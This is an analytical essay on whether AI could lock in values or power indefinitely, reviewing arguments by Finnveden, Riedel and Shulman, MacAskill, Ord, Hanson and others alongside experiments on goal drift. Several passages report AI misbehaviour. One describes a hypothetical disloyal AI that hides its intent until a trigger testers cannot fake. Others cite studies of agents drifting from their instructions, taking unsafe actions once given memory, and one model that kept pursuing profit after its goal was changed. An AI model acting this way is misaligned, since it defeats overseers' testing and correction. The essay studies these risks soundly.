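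Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected in an exchange that Davidson posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dominate either country, largely because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Economic size used to determine whether a state could defend itself, but he argues that it no longer does for a state whose nuclear force can survive a first strike.

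The gap with North Korea is ten times the ratio that defines DEA-100, although Sytsma measures income per person and Winter-Levy compares whole economies. So even a very large economic lead does not guarantee control over a nuclear-armed rival.

Davidson accepted that he should have addressed nuclear deterrence. He replied that a country with such a large economic lead would gain a large technological lead, which would probably let it disable its rivals' nuclear forces eventually. That is plausible, but it makes his conclusion depend on a military breakthrough as well as on growth. Rivals who expected the breakthrough would also have a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it happened.

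### Shutting rivals out of space

An economic lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that rivals could never get back. Davidson imagines a country that temporarily produces 90% of the world's output and claims the same share of the solar system's resources. Most of those resources lie beyond the Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Once technology reached its limits, other countries would learn to do everything the leader could, but they would still have only a tenth of the resources.

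This would preserve the leader's share without increasing it. To gain a larger share, the leader would have to keep others out. In a November podcast episode, Forethought (2026) discusses whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" in this way. SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's orbital launch capacity once Starship, the company's largest rocket, is flying. Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, would include space-based interceptors, which might let a country stop others from reaching orbit.

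The United States already has a large lead in space launch. SpaceX made a record 165 orbital launches in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has talked about 10,000 a year. But the 99% forecast depends on a rocket first becoming cheap and reliable. SpaceX also makes five of every six American launches, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so a government that wanted to control space would need to be sure of controlling the company.

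Rivals could resist by jamming or hacking satellites, damaging them with lasers from the ground, or attacking launch sites. Moving industry into orbit would give rivals more targets. Forethought's *Will we put data centers in space?* lists physical attack among the risks to orbital data centres.

Nuclear weapons might also allow a rival facing permanent exclusion from space to threaten unacceptable damage. A workshop summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2025), part of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, concluded that Golden Dome cannot fully protect the American homeland.

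Avi Parrack, who discussed the idea with Davidson in the Forethought episode, expects the United States to build the ability to dominate space but not use it, much as it held back during its atomic monopoly. If it tried to exclude its rivals, it would have to keep stopping their launches for as long as they could build rockets, whoever was in power.

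## The claim that AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years

Keeping rivals out of space forever would take a government whose purpose never changed. In *AGI and Lock-in*, which first appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would let people build an institution that pursued almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The goal might be to make decisions democratically, ban certain weapons, honour a particular religion or do whatever some group of people would have wanted.

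### The argument in three steps

The institution would need to store a detailed record of its values without ever losing any of it. It would also need AI systems that carried out those values faithfully, even in situations its founders had not imagined. Finally, it would have to survive disasters, rebels and rivals.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the first and last steps solid. They are less sure about the AI systems, because they cannot list and rule out every way that a system's goals might drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a civilisation could give up growth and new technology to avoid change. Stability for trillions of years would require leaving Earth before the Sun destroys it, and perhaps meeting aliens. Aliens aside, they still think such stability is more likely than not to be possible.

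The argument requires AGI but not superintelligence. It allows for a delay between the arrival of AGI and the point when stable institutions become possible, since sufficiently reliable systems could take longer to develop.

AI matters for storing values because written rules leave many questions unanswered. For example, we cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible about genetic engineering. An institution could instead store minds, either emulations of human brains or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. When a new dilemma came up, the institution could run one of these minds and ask it.

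### Copies and majority votes

A stored mind is a long string of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Hardware faults occasionally flip a bit, but an institution can correct these errors by keeping several copies, comparing them regularly and resetting each bit to the value it has in most copies.

Suppose that each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, which is far worse than real hardware, and that the institution compares the copies once a year. With three copies, it loses the bit only if at least two flip in the same year. In general, if there are *n* copies (an odd number) and each flips with probability *p*, the yearly chance of losing the bit is the sum of

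C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* copies out of *n*.

| Copies | Yearly chance of losing the bit | Chance of keeping it for a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 71% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 98.8% |
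| 11 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 99.96% |

Each additional pair of copies makes a loss roughly 30 times less likely, so a modest amount of extra storage can keep data intact for much longer. Better hardware reduces the number of copies needed. If each bit flipped on average only once in 180 million years and the institution compared copies every day, five copies would have about a 99.99% chance of keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years.

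Calculations need similar protection, because a single error can spread through everything that follows. An institution could run each part of a calculation on several machines and pass on the most common answer. A calculation with *w* operations then needs hardware proportional to *w* log *w*. Going from a million operations to a trillion only doubles the hardware needed per operation.

All of this assumes the copies fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an event that destroys or corrupts every copy at once. The chance of keeping the bit for a million years is then about 0.005%, whether the institution has 11 copies or 11 billion. Extra copies protect only against independent failures, so after the first few, almost all the remaining risk comes from events that affect every copy.

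A meteorite can destroy every copy in one building, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest spreading copies around the world and replacing any that are lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all. They cite Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending human civilisation or humanity itself this century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. But asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants, and an AI civilisation with nuclear power or enough stored energy would not need sunlight.

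Deliberate attacks are harder to dismiss. The three say cybersecurity is their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need, since a hack might do worldwide damage if power is very centralised. Identical copies of an AI system share weaknesses, so an attack that works on one will probably work on all. Using several different designs would help, but those systems might also interpret the institution's values differently.

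### Keeping a learning system's goals fixed

Error correction ensures that a program runs as written, but an AI system that runs correctly can still change its goals as it learns. Suppose an institution exists to protect democracy, and people later start copying their minds. The institution's AI has to decide whether each copy gets a vote. To decide, it has to learn about minds and copies, and this might change what it means by "democracy".

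This would be less of a problem if designers could store an AI's goals separately from everything else it knows. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and the values of AGI might be too. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore describe how an institution could stay the same even if its individual AI systems sometimes drifted:

- It could regularly reset its working systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
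- It could ask systems that had learned very little since the founding to supervise those that had learned a lot.
- For important decisions, it could start many fresh copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare their conclusions.

The last method works like the majority vote on bits and has the same weakness. If one copy changes its mind because of the order in which it heard the arguments, the others will outvote it. But if an argument persuades every copy, the vote won't help the institution decide whether its judges have learned something or drifted.

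A sufficiently cautious institution could refuse to consider such arguments. It could stop philosophical inquiry, and if necessary technological development, so that its systems never encountered a question the founders had not settled. The three accept that this limits their claim, because if everyone who thinks hard enough about ethics ends up with similar views, only institutions that avoid some of this thinking could stay committed to very different values.

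Testing has a similar gap. Testers could simulate many situations to see whether an AI remains loyal, but a disloyal AI could wait for a signal that they cannot fake. For example, it might rebel only after seeing the factors of a particular enormous number, which the AI could easily check but the testers would find practically impossible to produce. The institution could respond by supervising its AI closely whenever something unprecedented happened, or by reading the AI's internal calculations to find the plan. Whether the second method works depends on progress in interpretability.

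The institution also needs AI systems that have the right goals to begin with, and developers do not yet know how to ensure this. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only a fairly easy version of this alignment problem, because the systems need not be smarter than people and their values need only be close to what the founders wanted. The systems can also be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban better AI that it did not trust.

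That last advantage disappears if the institution has rivals, because careless competitors would gain an edge by putting less effort into checking their successors. If nobody solves the alignment problem, the three expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, not a return to ordinary human politics.

### Whether current AI systems keep their goals

Copying a trained AI model preserves it exactly because the copy contains the same numbers. Researchers have instead studied what happens when developers train a model further or when it works for a long time.

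Further training (fine-tuning) often weakens a model's values even if nobody intends it to. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that this effect is inherent in fine-tuning. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which as few as 10 malicious examples compromised a model's safety training. It also cites earlier experiments in which training on computer code did the least damage, because code has little in common with safety examples.

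*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) trained several models on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry. Direct requests for harmful content succeeded about 2% of the time before this training and 20–60% of the time after it. Mixing in 3,000 examples from the original safety training kept the rate at about 2%. Models taught values from the start of their training still scored best on tests of those values, but their scores fell too, and they were not clearly better at resisting harmful requests.

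Some kinds of training seem to make values more durable. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) devoted 5% of a round of an OpenAI model's training to rewarding traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They then tried to corrupt the model by training it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. Its behaviour worsened less than that of a comparison model without the trait training. They say they need further work to find out why. The stage of training also matters. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that models' values shifted quickly when the models learned to imitate example answers, and hardly changed when they later learned from people's preferences between answers.

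Running a model for a long time is a different test, because the model stays the same while its record of past events grows. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, asked AI agents to manage a simulated share portfolio. An agent might be told to minimise carbon emissions, for example, while emails and news articles put pressure on it to make more money. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed its instructions almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all four models drifted from their instructions to some extent.

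Newer models drift less. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test over 30 simulated quarters, and every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed on course apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then asked the newer models to take over portfolios that GPT-4o-mini had already allowed to drift. Several continued the drift, and others recognised the correct goal but did not fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resistant across all the tests.

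These results support going back to a fresh copy, but they also show that this may not be enough. A new official who reads a corrupt predecessor's files may learn the wrong lessons from them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found something similar within a single agent. In one set of trials, the models never behaved unsafely when they had no memory of earlier tasks, but they took some unsafe actions once they could consult such a memory. An institution would have to decide how much history its fresh judges may see, and they need some of it to judge a case competently.

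Persistence can also be a fault. Menon and colleagues told some agents to maximise profit and later told them to minimise emissions instead. The standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An institution meant to remain open to voters' decisions would need AI systems that gave up goals when voters changed them and at no other time.

Experiments on self-modification come closest to what a long-lived institution would do. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide a model's answers. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the values in the prompts, even after more than 100 revisions in the longest run. But Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The trained models also never changed, so they could have kept putting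 the same values back.

None of these experiments comes close to a million years, but AI could provide evidence that history cannot, because an institution could test millions of copies of an AI, while nobody can observe millions of empires. If a system behaves faithfully in all of *n* independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of failing another test of the same kind is below 3/*n*. Passing three million tests would therefore support a failure rate below one in a million. But the tests would show little about situations nobody had thought to simulate, and an institution that kept changing would meet many of them.

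### What made past regimes unstable

Even if an institution's AI systems were perfectly loyal, somebody else could still overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine why governments have fallen or changed in the past and what AI might do about each cause.

| Source of change | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years | A world government, which would have no foreign rivals on Earth |
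| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the course of communist states | AI systems that do not age, or medicine that stops people ageing |
| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | The end of major inventions, or a ruling coalition too far ahead for any invention to matter |
| Coups and revolutions | Soldiers changed sides or refused to defend a regime | Loyal AI systems in the army, police and administration |

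How much each cause matters is uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an unpublished analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which the three also cite, suggests that dictators would stay in power only four years longer on average if nobody aged. Most dictators apparently lose power for other reasons, so ending ageing would do little to keep an institution stable unless it dealt with those reasons too.

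Revolts destroyed the Qin dynasty, whose rulers depended on officials and soldiers who could desert them. Loyal AI systems might remove this weakness. A government that used them for these jobs would not need its subjects' cooperation, so the subjects would have to defeat it by force.

Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, gives a similar list and adds two causes. Governments have never been able to watch everything in their territory, and many elected governments do not want to freeze society because they are still trying to improve it. Technology could give governments far more control and eventually leave less to improve. His most extreme example is a society of digital people living on a server, whose owner could program it to reset the society whenever something important changed.

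Karnofsky makes an exception for competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still be attacked from outside, and he sees no particular reason why better technology would end that threat. It might end if one society gained an overwhelming lead, if the great powers divided up the galaxy, or if settlements in space were easy to defend. But these all depend on relations between societies, and total control at home would not bring any of them about.

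The last step of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in* also assumes the most. It supposes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and given it the means to defend itself. The paper then argues that the institution could stay dominant by producing far more loyal AI systems than there are people or disloyal AI systems, and using them to watch anyone who might threaten it.

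This surveillance would have been unaffordable in 2022. Renting eight advanced AI chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. One such set for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After another decade like that, the cost would be between $2 trillion and $120 trillion a year, and an economy run by AI might be much larger than today's. They also doubt that an institution would have to watch everyone. It might be enough to stop people from building powerful weapons and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

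An institution that already controls nearly everything therefore seems able to stay dominant, but the argument gives much less reason to expect such an institution to exist. Karnofsky thinks the future might still be predictable if competition persists, because the most ambitious and aggressive digital beings would fill most of the galaxy. He contrasts this with "true dynamism", in which the future stays open, perhaps because people have deliberately prevented both lock-in and unrestrained competition.

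### From what is feasible to what is likely

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their argument is mostly about what would be feasible. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution they could not later change. But the three also discuss why some people might want to, and they argue that even a small yearly chance of entering a stable state adds up over time.

Authoritarian leaders have often wanted lasting influence. People with more generous aims might want permanent protection for individual freedom, or a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. Even people who want future generations to decide everything might want to guarantee them safe conditions for doing so. AI could also make the world so rich that making all these arrangements last would cost only a small share of its income. The three researchers see getting powerful groups to agree as a much larger obstacle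 than expense.

People might also start making institutions more stable without caring about the distant future. If AI made technology and politics move many times faster, a single year could bring as many wars and shifts of power as a generation does now. Anyone who wanted to live safely through the next few decades would need much more stable institutions, and once those existed, making them last longer might take little extra effort.

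The three suggest that the world's values could reach lasting stability without deliberate effort if inventions ran out, people stopped ageing, AI systems were easy to align with any goal, and every goal was equally compatible with gaining power. The last condition is the strategy-stealing assumption, so values would not stabilize this way if Hanson is right that some keep outcompeting others.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) goes further and argues that events this century will probably have lasting effects. MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", which suggests a state that nobody can leave. He calls an effect persistently path-dependent if it could easily have turned out otherwise, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably makes the future better or worse. For example, if either the United States or China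 came to dominate the world after superintelligence arrived, its system of government might change beyond recognition over the following centuries. Nothing specific would have been locked in, but the future could still be very different from what it would have been if the other country had won.

He adds several ways this could happen. One is immortality. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Another is designing new beings. A dictator who could choose the next generation's preferences would not need to spy on it, because it would sincerely support him. The same power could stop moral progress in a democracy, if that progress depends on young people growing up without their parents' opinions.

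People might also edit their own minds. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and someone who chose to obey a teacher could make sure he never wanted to stop. MacAskill worries that social pressure might lead many ordinary people to make such changes.

These mechanisms all prevent change from within, but a ruler with a million loyal copies could still lose a war. MacAskill therefore also relies on a global concentration of power, a lasting advantage for defence over attack, or an end to technological surprises. He considers one of these fairly likely because he expects rapid AI progress to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than the rest. The disputes about leads apply to this expectation too, and he does not settle them in his essay.

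MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely possible outcomes spread around their average. Suppose the future will be either good or bad, and each is equally likely today. The expected variance falls by a third if, by 2100, an informed observer will be about 79% sure which it will be. It falls by the same amount if there is a one in three chance that the century settles the question completely and the odds otherwise stay even.

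His estimate is therefore consistent with both a century that only changes the odds and one that might decide everything. He presents it as his own view rather than the result of a calculation, and it attributes two-thirds of the variance to later centuries.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson had already challenged an earlier version of this argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The book argued that AGI could let whoever is in power lock in their values indefinitely, partly because software can be kept running forever.

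Hanson replies that immortality does not help anyone take over the world. Until recently, people thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely. We can just as easily imagine immortal AI systems that never stop competing. MacAskill's later essay is consistent with this, since it treats immortality and the concentration of power as separate mechanisms. But Hanson also complains that the book's only takeover scenario that seems remotely sufficient is Bostrom's, in which a single AI rapidly outgrows everyone else. An agreement among most of the great powers could also create a dominant institution, as *AGI and Lock-in* supposes. Neither work shows that such an agreement is likely.

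He also denies that immortality makes values stable. Companies, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values often change a great deal. Software does not age, but he says it "consistently rots". He doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate module that learning does not change.

A company changes partly because new people replace its founders, and an institution that could restart its founders at any time would avoid this source of change. Software usually rots because the world around it changes. A program from 1995 may still be identical, bit for bit, but fail to run on a modern computer. An institution could prevent this by maintaining the old hardware or by slowing down change everywhere. Only an institution without serious rivals could do the second, because one that refused to update its software while others improved theirs would fall behind. So Hanson's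 objection is weak against a dominant institution but much stronger against one that has to compete. The fine-tuning experiments also support his doubts about a separate module for values, at least in current models, since lessons about chemistry would not have weakened their safety training if their values were stored separately.

Hanson expects even a power that ruled the Earth to meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so no order could count on lasting forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman largely agree, naming alien civilisations as the main exception to their argument, and they also expect first contact to be billions of years away. But global value lock-in requires only a million years or so, a thousandth of Hanson's estimate. His point counts against the claim about trillions of years and hardly affects the claim about millions, unless aliens are much closer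 than either side thinks.

Hanson's last objection is to MacAskill's remedy. MacAskill hoped for a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which humanity would be safe from catastrophe and could debate what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. He also suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous. He recognised a "lock-in paradox", because we would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson thinks MacAskill underestimated the danger, because a central power strong enough to hold back every country for centuries could also impose its own values on them permanently.

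*AGI and Lock-in* offers a partial reply. An institution could be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as votes or moral reflection. Its AI systems would then protect the voting procedure and leave the results open. This might work if the founders designed the system well and nobody seized it first. But the list of approved sources would itself be locked in, and a group that captured the institution while its AI systems were still being built could reduce the list to its own wishes. MacAskill's 2025 essay acknowledges that world institutions would lack outside pressure to change and that would-be dictators tend to be unusually cruel, which if anything makes Hanson's worry more serious. Karnofsky's "true dynamism" has the same problem if preserving it requires someone with the power to stop everyone else.

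Hanson's alternative is to let competition continue. He guesses that values would take much longer to converge that way than if a central power regulated competition.

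## How much evidence the claim of a decisive century needs

MacAskill now expects this century to narrow the range of possible futures considerably, but he used to argue that nobody had good enough evidence for such a claim. The philosopher Derek Parfit had written that we live during "the hinge of history". In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) concluded that this was quite unlikely. His critics accepted many of the same facts about the present but started from very different prior probabilities.

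### MacAskill's starting point

MacAskill measures influence by how much expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources directly instead of investing it for later. Investing includes recruiting more altruists as well as saving money. He tests the claim that we are among the very most influential of the astronomical number of people who will ever live. He takes this to mean the top million in his calculations.

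Influence, under this definition, depends partly on what people can know. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the entire future but had no way of knowing it would have lived at a "pivotal" time, but not an influential one. Similarly, a century could lock in the world's values without being influential if nobody alive could foresee the outcome or change it. A reason to doubt that we are influential is therefore not necessarily a reason to doubt that lock-in will happen.

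MacAskill takes his prior from the self-sampling assumption, under which you treat yourself, before considering any evidence, as a random pick from everyone who ever lives. For example, the probability that you are one of the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the probability that you are among the million most influential is 1 in a million trillion. If only 100 trillion are still to come, it is 1 in 100 million.

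MacAskill then asks how much the evidence could raise this probability. Raising it from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case for a coming lock-in, or for a temporary peak in the risk of extinction, consists of informal arguments about events that have not happened. MacAskill sees no reason to give these arguments much more weight than one good trial.

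MacAskill also calls the claim "fishy", which is different from unlikely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is extremely unlikely, but if the cards come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, if you conclude from an argument that you live at the most important time ever, a mistake in the argument is a more likely explanation. As an example of people overrating their own time, he cites Li Si, an adviser who urged the king of Qin to conquer the other kingdoms because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages". The example is awkward because the conquest succeeded and shaped Chinese government for many centuries, but Li Si was still wrong if he meant that no later moment would matter as much.

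### Ord's alternative prior

MacAskill published an earlier version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019). He counted centuries instead of people. He assumed about a million centuries to come, considered only the first tenth, and got a prior of 1 in 100,000.

Toby Ord replied in the comments that this argument's conclusion depends mostly on the prior, which should favour early times. Extinction or a permanent lock-in can happen only once, so if it happens early, it cannot happen later. Ord therefore used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives an event that has not happened in *n* periods a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is 1 in 2,002. Ord prefers a variant that treats very high and very low rates as more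 likely than moderate ones, which gives 1/(2*n* + 2), or 1 in 4,002.

He would also measure time in human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the next century counts as a twentieth of history so far. This raises the chance to about 5% with Laplace's rule and 2.5% with the variant. The 5% figure is 5,000 times MacAskill's 1 in 100,000 and five million times his 1 in 100 million.

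| Prior | Starting probability | After a Bayes factor of 100 | Bayes factor needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, with 100 trillion people to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 million |
| MacAskill in 2019, by centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Ord's variant, by centuries | 1 in 4,002 | 2.4% | 4,001 |
| Laplace's rule, by centuries | 1 in 2,002 | 4.8% | 2,001 |
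| Ord's variant, by lives | 2.5% | 72% | 39 |
| Laplace's rule, by lives | 5% | 84% | 19 |

So evidence that should persuade someone who starts with Ord's prior by lives would leave MacAskill almost certain that the claim is false. But the rows describe different claims. MacAskill's priors are about which person or time is the most influential, while Ord's are about whether an event such as lock-in happens this century. MacAskill pointed out this difference, adding that a lock-in might be likely this century even if we could do nothing about it.

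Counting people makes the difference even larger. About eight billion people are alive today, so even if they included all of the million most influential people, someone picked at random would have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of being one. The prior in the first row suits MacAskill's question of whether an altruist should spend money now or save it. It is a poor starting point for forecasting lock-in, because it would stay tiny even if this century were certain to decide everything.

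Ord's prior has problems too. MacAskill objected that the first person ever to live could use Laplace's rule to conclude that they had a 50% chance of being the strongest person in history. Ord answered that he would not use the rule for a superlative like this when the total population is known. He would use it for events that prevent later ones, such as extinction and permanent lock-in.

MacAskill also objected that the result depends on whether the count starts at, say, the origin of mammals or the Industrial Revolution. And if Ord's prior were right, the event should probably have happened already. Ord conceded that when time is counted in centuries, Laplace's rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the event would not have happened by now, which "reflects poorly on the prior".

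Ord suggested that somebody who cannot choose between the priors should mix them. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% weight to Ord's 1 in 2,002 and 90% to MacAskill's 1 in 100,000. The mixture is about 1 in 17,000, and most of it comes from Ord's prior. But a commenter noted that 2,000 uneventful centuries are evidence against a prior that made an early event likely. If the forecaster updates the weights on this evidence, the weight on Ord's prior drops from 10% to less than 0.01%, and the mixture falls back to about 1 in 100,000. Ord accepted that this could reduce or eliminate the effect of mixing.

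Another commenter averaged over several simple patterns in which influence rises, falls or peaks. After accounting for people's ability to affect the future but not the past, he put the chance that the most influential moment had already passed at more than half, and the chance that it would come in the next ten centuries at about 2%. Spread evenly, that is 1 in 500 per century.

### Mogensen's reply

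Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill replaced Parfit's claim with a different one by including a vast future population in it. Anyone who knew that MacAskill's version was true would know that humanity would survive, so there would be no urgent need to prevent extinction this century. Parfit meant almost the opposite, that our survival is especially uncertain now.

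Mogensen suggests requiring only that the *expected* population is vast. Let *N* be the number of people still to come, in millions. If we knew *N*, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/*N*. Since we don't, the prior is the average of 1/*N* over possible futures, which can be much higher than 1 divided by the average of *N*. For example, if *N* is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000,000, the average of 1/*N* is about 5%, while 1 divided by the average of *N* is about 1 in 500,000.

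In Mogensen's example, there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. The prior is then at least 1 in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's prior of one in a million trillion.

This correction supports claims about extinction much more than claims about lock-in. Nearly all of the increase comes from futures with few people, where the chance of being among the most influential is high. If a locked-in order would rule trillions of people, the chance of being among the most influential in that future is as small as MacAskill said.

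In March 2020, MacAskill restated his prior as a 1/*n* chance that ours is the most influential century if civilisation lasts *n* centuries. This leaves open how long civilisation will last. His published chapter keeps this approach but applies it to people rather than centuries. He therefore did not have to claim that extinction is unlikely, only that we are unlikely to be both at the start of a vast future and among its most influential people.

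MacAskill's chapter also argues, without relying on the prior, that people in the future can probably do more good with our money than we can. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, approved of torture and had never heard of most threats to humanity's survival. We would do more good with that person's money than they would have done. Mogensen replies that MacAskill mostly compares us with earlier people and says little to show that those people were more influential than the people before them. Mogensen adds that if investing has become more valuable at the same rate as spending, the trend gives us no reason to wait.

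Greater knowledge helps future people only if they can still use it to change things, and after a lock-in they might not be able to.

### What is unusual about the present

Both sides agree that our time is unusual. MacAskill thinks that everyone living on one planet should greatly raise the probability that this century is decisive. One disaster could hit everybody, a given sum of money is a larger share of the world's wealth than it would be in an interstellar civilisation, and anyone can contact almost anyone else immediately. But these conditions may last a long time. Light takes about an hour to cross the asteroid belt, so people spread across the solar system could still influence one another easily, and MacAskill thinks we may stay mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

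MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument for the claim. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth this fast must therefore be temporary, and technologies that decide the future are more likely to appear while it lasts. He says that even if someone thinks there is only a 10% chance that the most influential time is one of unusually fast growth, they should think there is at least a 10% chance that it falls within the 10,000-year period we live in.

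But 10,000 years contain 100 centuries. If the 10% is spread evenly over them, each century has a probability of 1 in 1,000. This is why MacAskill says that growth makes the next few thousand years look important without singling out the present.

Ord's prior already accounts for how early in history we live, while MacAskill treats our early position as evidence that should move us away from the prior. MacAskill agreed that earlier generations deserve extra weight and did not think it mattered much where a forecaster adds it. But the forecaster should add it only once, so someone who starts from Ord's 5% cannot then raise that figure to account for our early position.

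One reason to favour this century over the other 99 is the theory that AI will greatly accelerate research. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could produce a century of technological progress in much less time. If they are right, the crucial inventions will probably not be spread evenly over 10,000 years. MacAskill has also changed his mind, at least in part. The transcript of his interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours has a section headed "Will was wrong(ish) on AI timelines and hinge of history".

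### Why three arguments may count as one

Someone who starts at 1 in 1,000 needs a Bayes factor of 999 to reach even odds. Three independent pieces of evidence with a factor of 10 each are enough, because they multiply to 1,000.

We can multiply the factors from several pieces of evidence only if each piece would still be informative after we had learned the others. A forecaster might cite Bostrom's argument about fast takeoffs, the RAND simulations with an intelligence explosion and Kokotajlo's estimate of how far a leading project could get ahead. All three rely heavily on the assumption that AI will greatly speed up the leader's own research. If that assumption is all that makes them persuasive, together they provide a single factor of 10, and the probability rises to only about 1%.

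Suppose instead that each of the three arguments adds some evidence beyond the others, but there is a 5% chance that they share a mistake that would make all three look convincing even if the claim were false. Their combined Bayes factor then cannot exceed 1/0.05, or 20, so the probability rises to at most about 2%. More arguments with the same possible mistake could not raise this limit.

MacAskill's 2019 post contains a similar limit. He guesses that at least one of the past 100 centuries would have looked like the hinge of history to people living then, perhaps because of a new religion or a world war. If such false alarms occur in 1% of centuries, the fact that our own century looks like the hinge has a Bayes factor of at most 100. If they occur in 10%, the limit is 10.

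This limit applies to the general impression that our time is special. More specific evidence could exceed it, because specific false alarms are rarer. Many generations have thought they lived at a turning point, but none has seen machines take over scientific research. A forecaster who wants a large Bayes factor therefore needs observations that would be very surprising if competition were going to continue. Today's close race between AI companies is not such an observation, though it is also only weak evidence that competition will continue.

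### Counting steps and routes

A forecast of lock-in through a takeover requires at least three steps: somebody gains a decisive lead, uses it to take control, and creates an order that lasts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these steps have probabilities of 30%, 50% and 40%, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened. The probability of all three is then only 6%, even though each might seem plausible. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to take control, and the Qin dynasty took control of China but did not create an order that lasted.

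A forecaster can also make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. For example, the forecaster could split the third step, "an order that lasts", into six requirements: the order must preserve its records, keep its AI systems' goals fixed, and survive hackers, rebels, natural disasters and foreign rivals. If each requirement gets 80%, the probability of the third step falls from 40% to 26%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new.

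The usual mistake is to estimate the probability of each requirement separately. An order that has already kept its AI systems loyal through several crises has probably also dealt with hackers and rebels, so the later probabilities should be higher than if each were estimated alone. A useful check is to compare the product of these probabilities with a direct estimate of the whole step. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, and it may be the product.

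A long list of steps also describes only one route. Lock-in could instead come from an agreement between the great powers, from the division of space into territories that are easy to defend, or from selection that continues until values stop changing. If each of these has a 5% chance, and all the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.94 × 0.95^3 = 19%.

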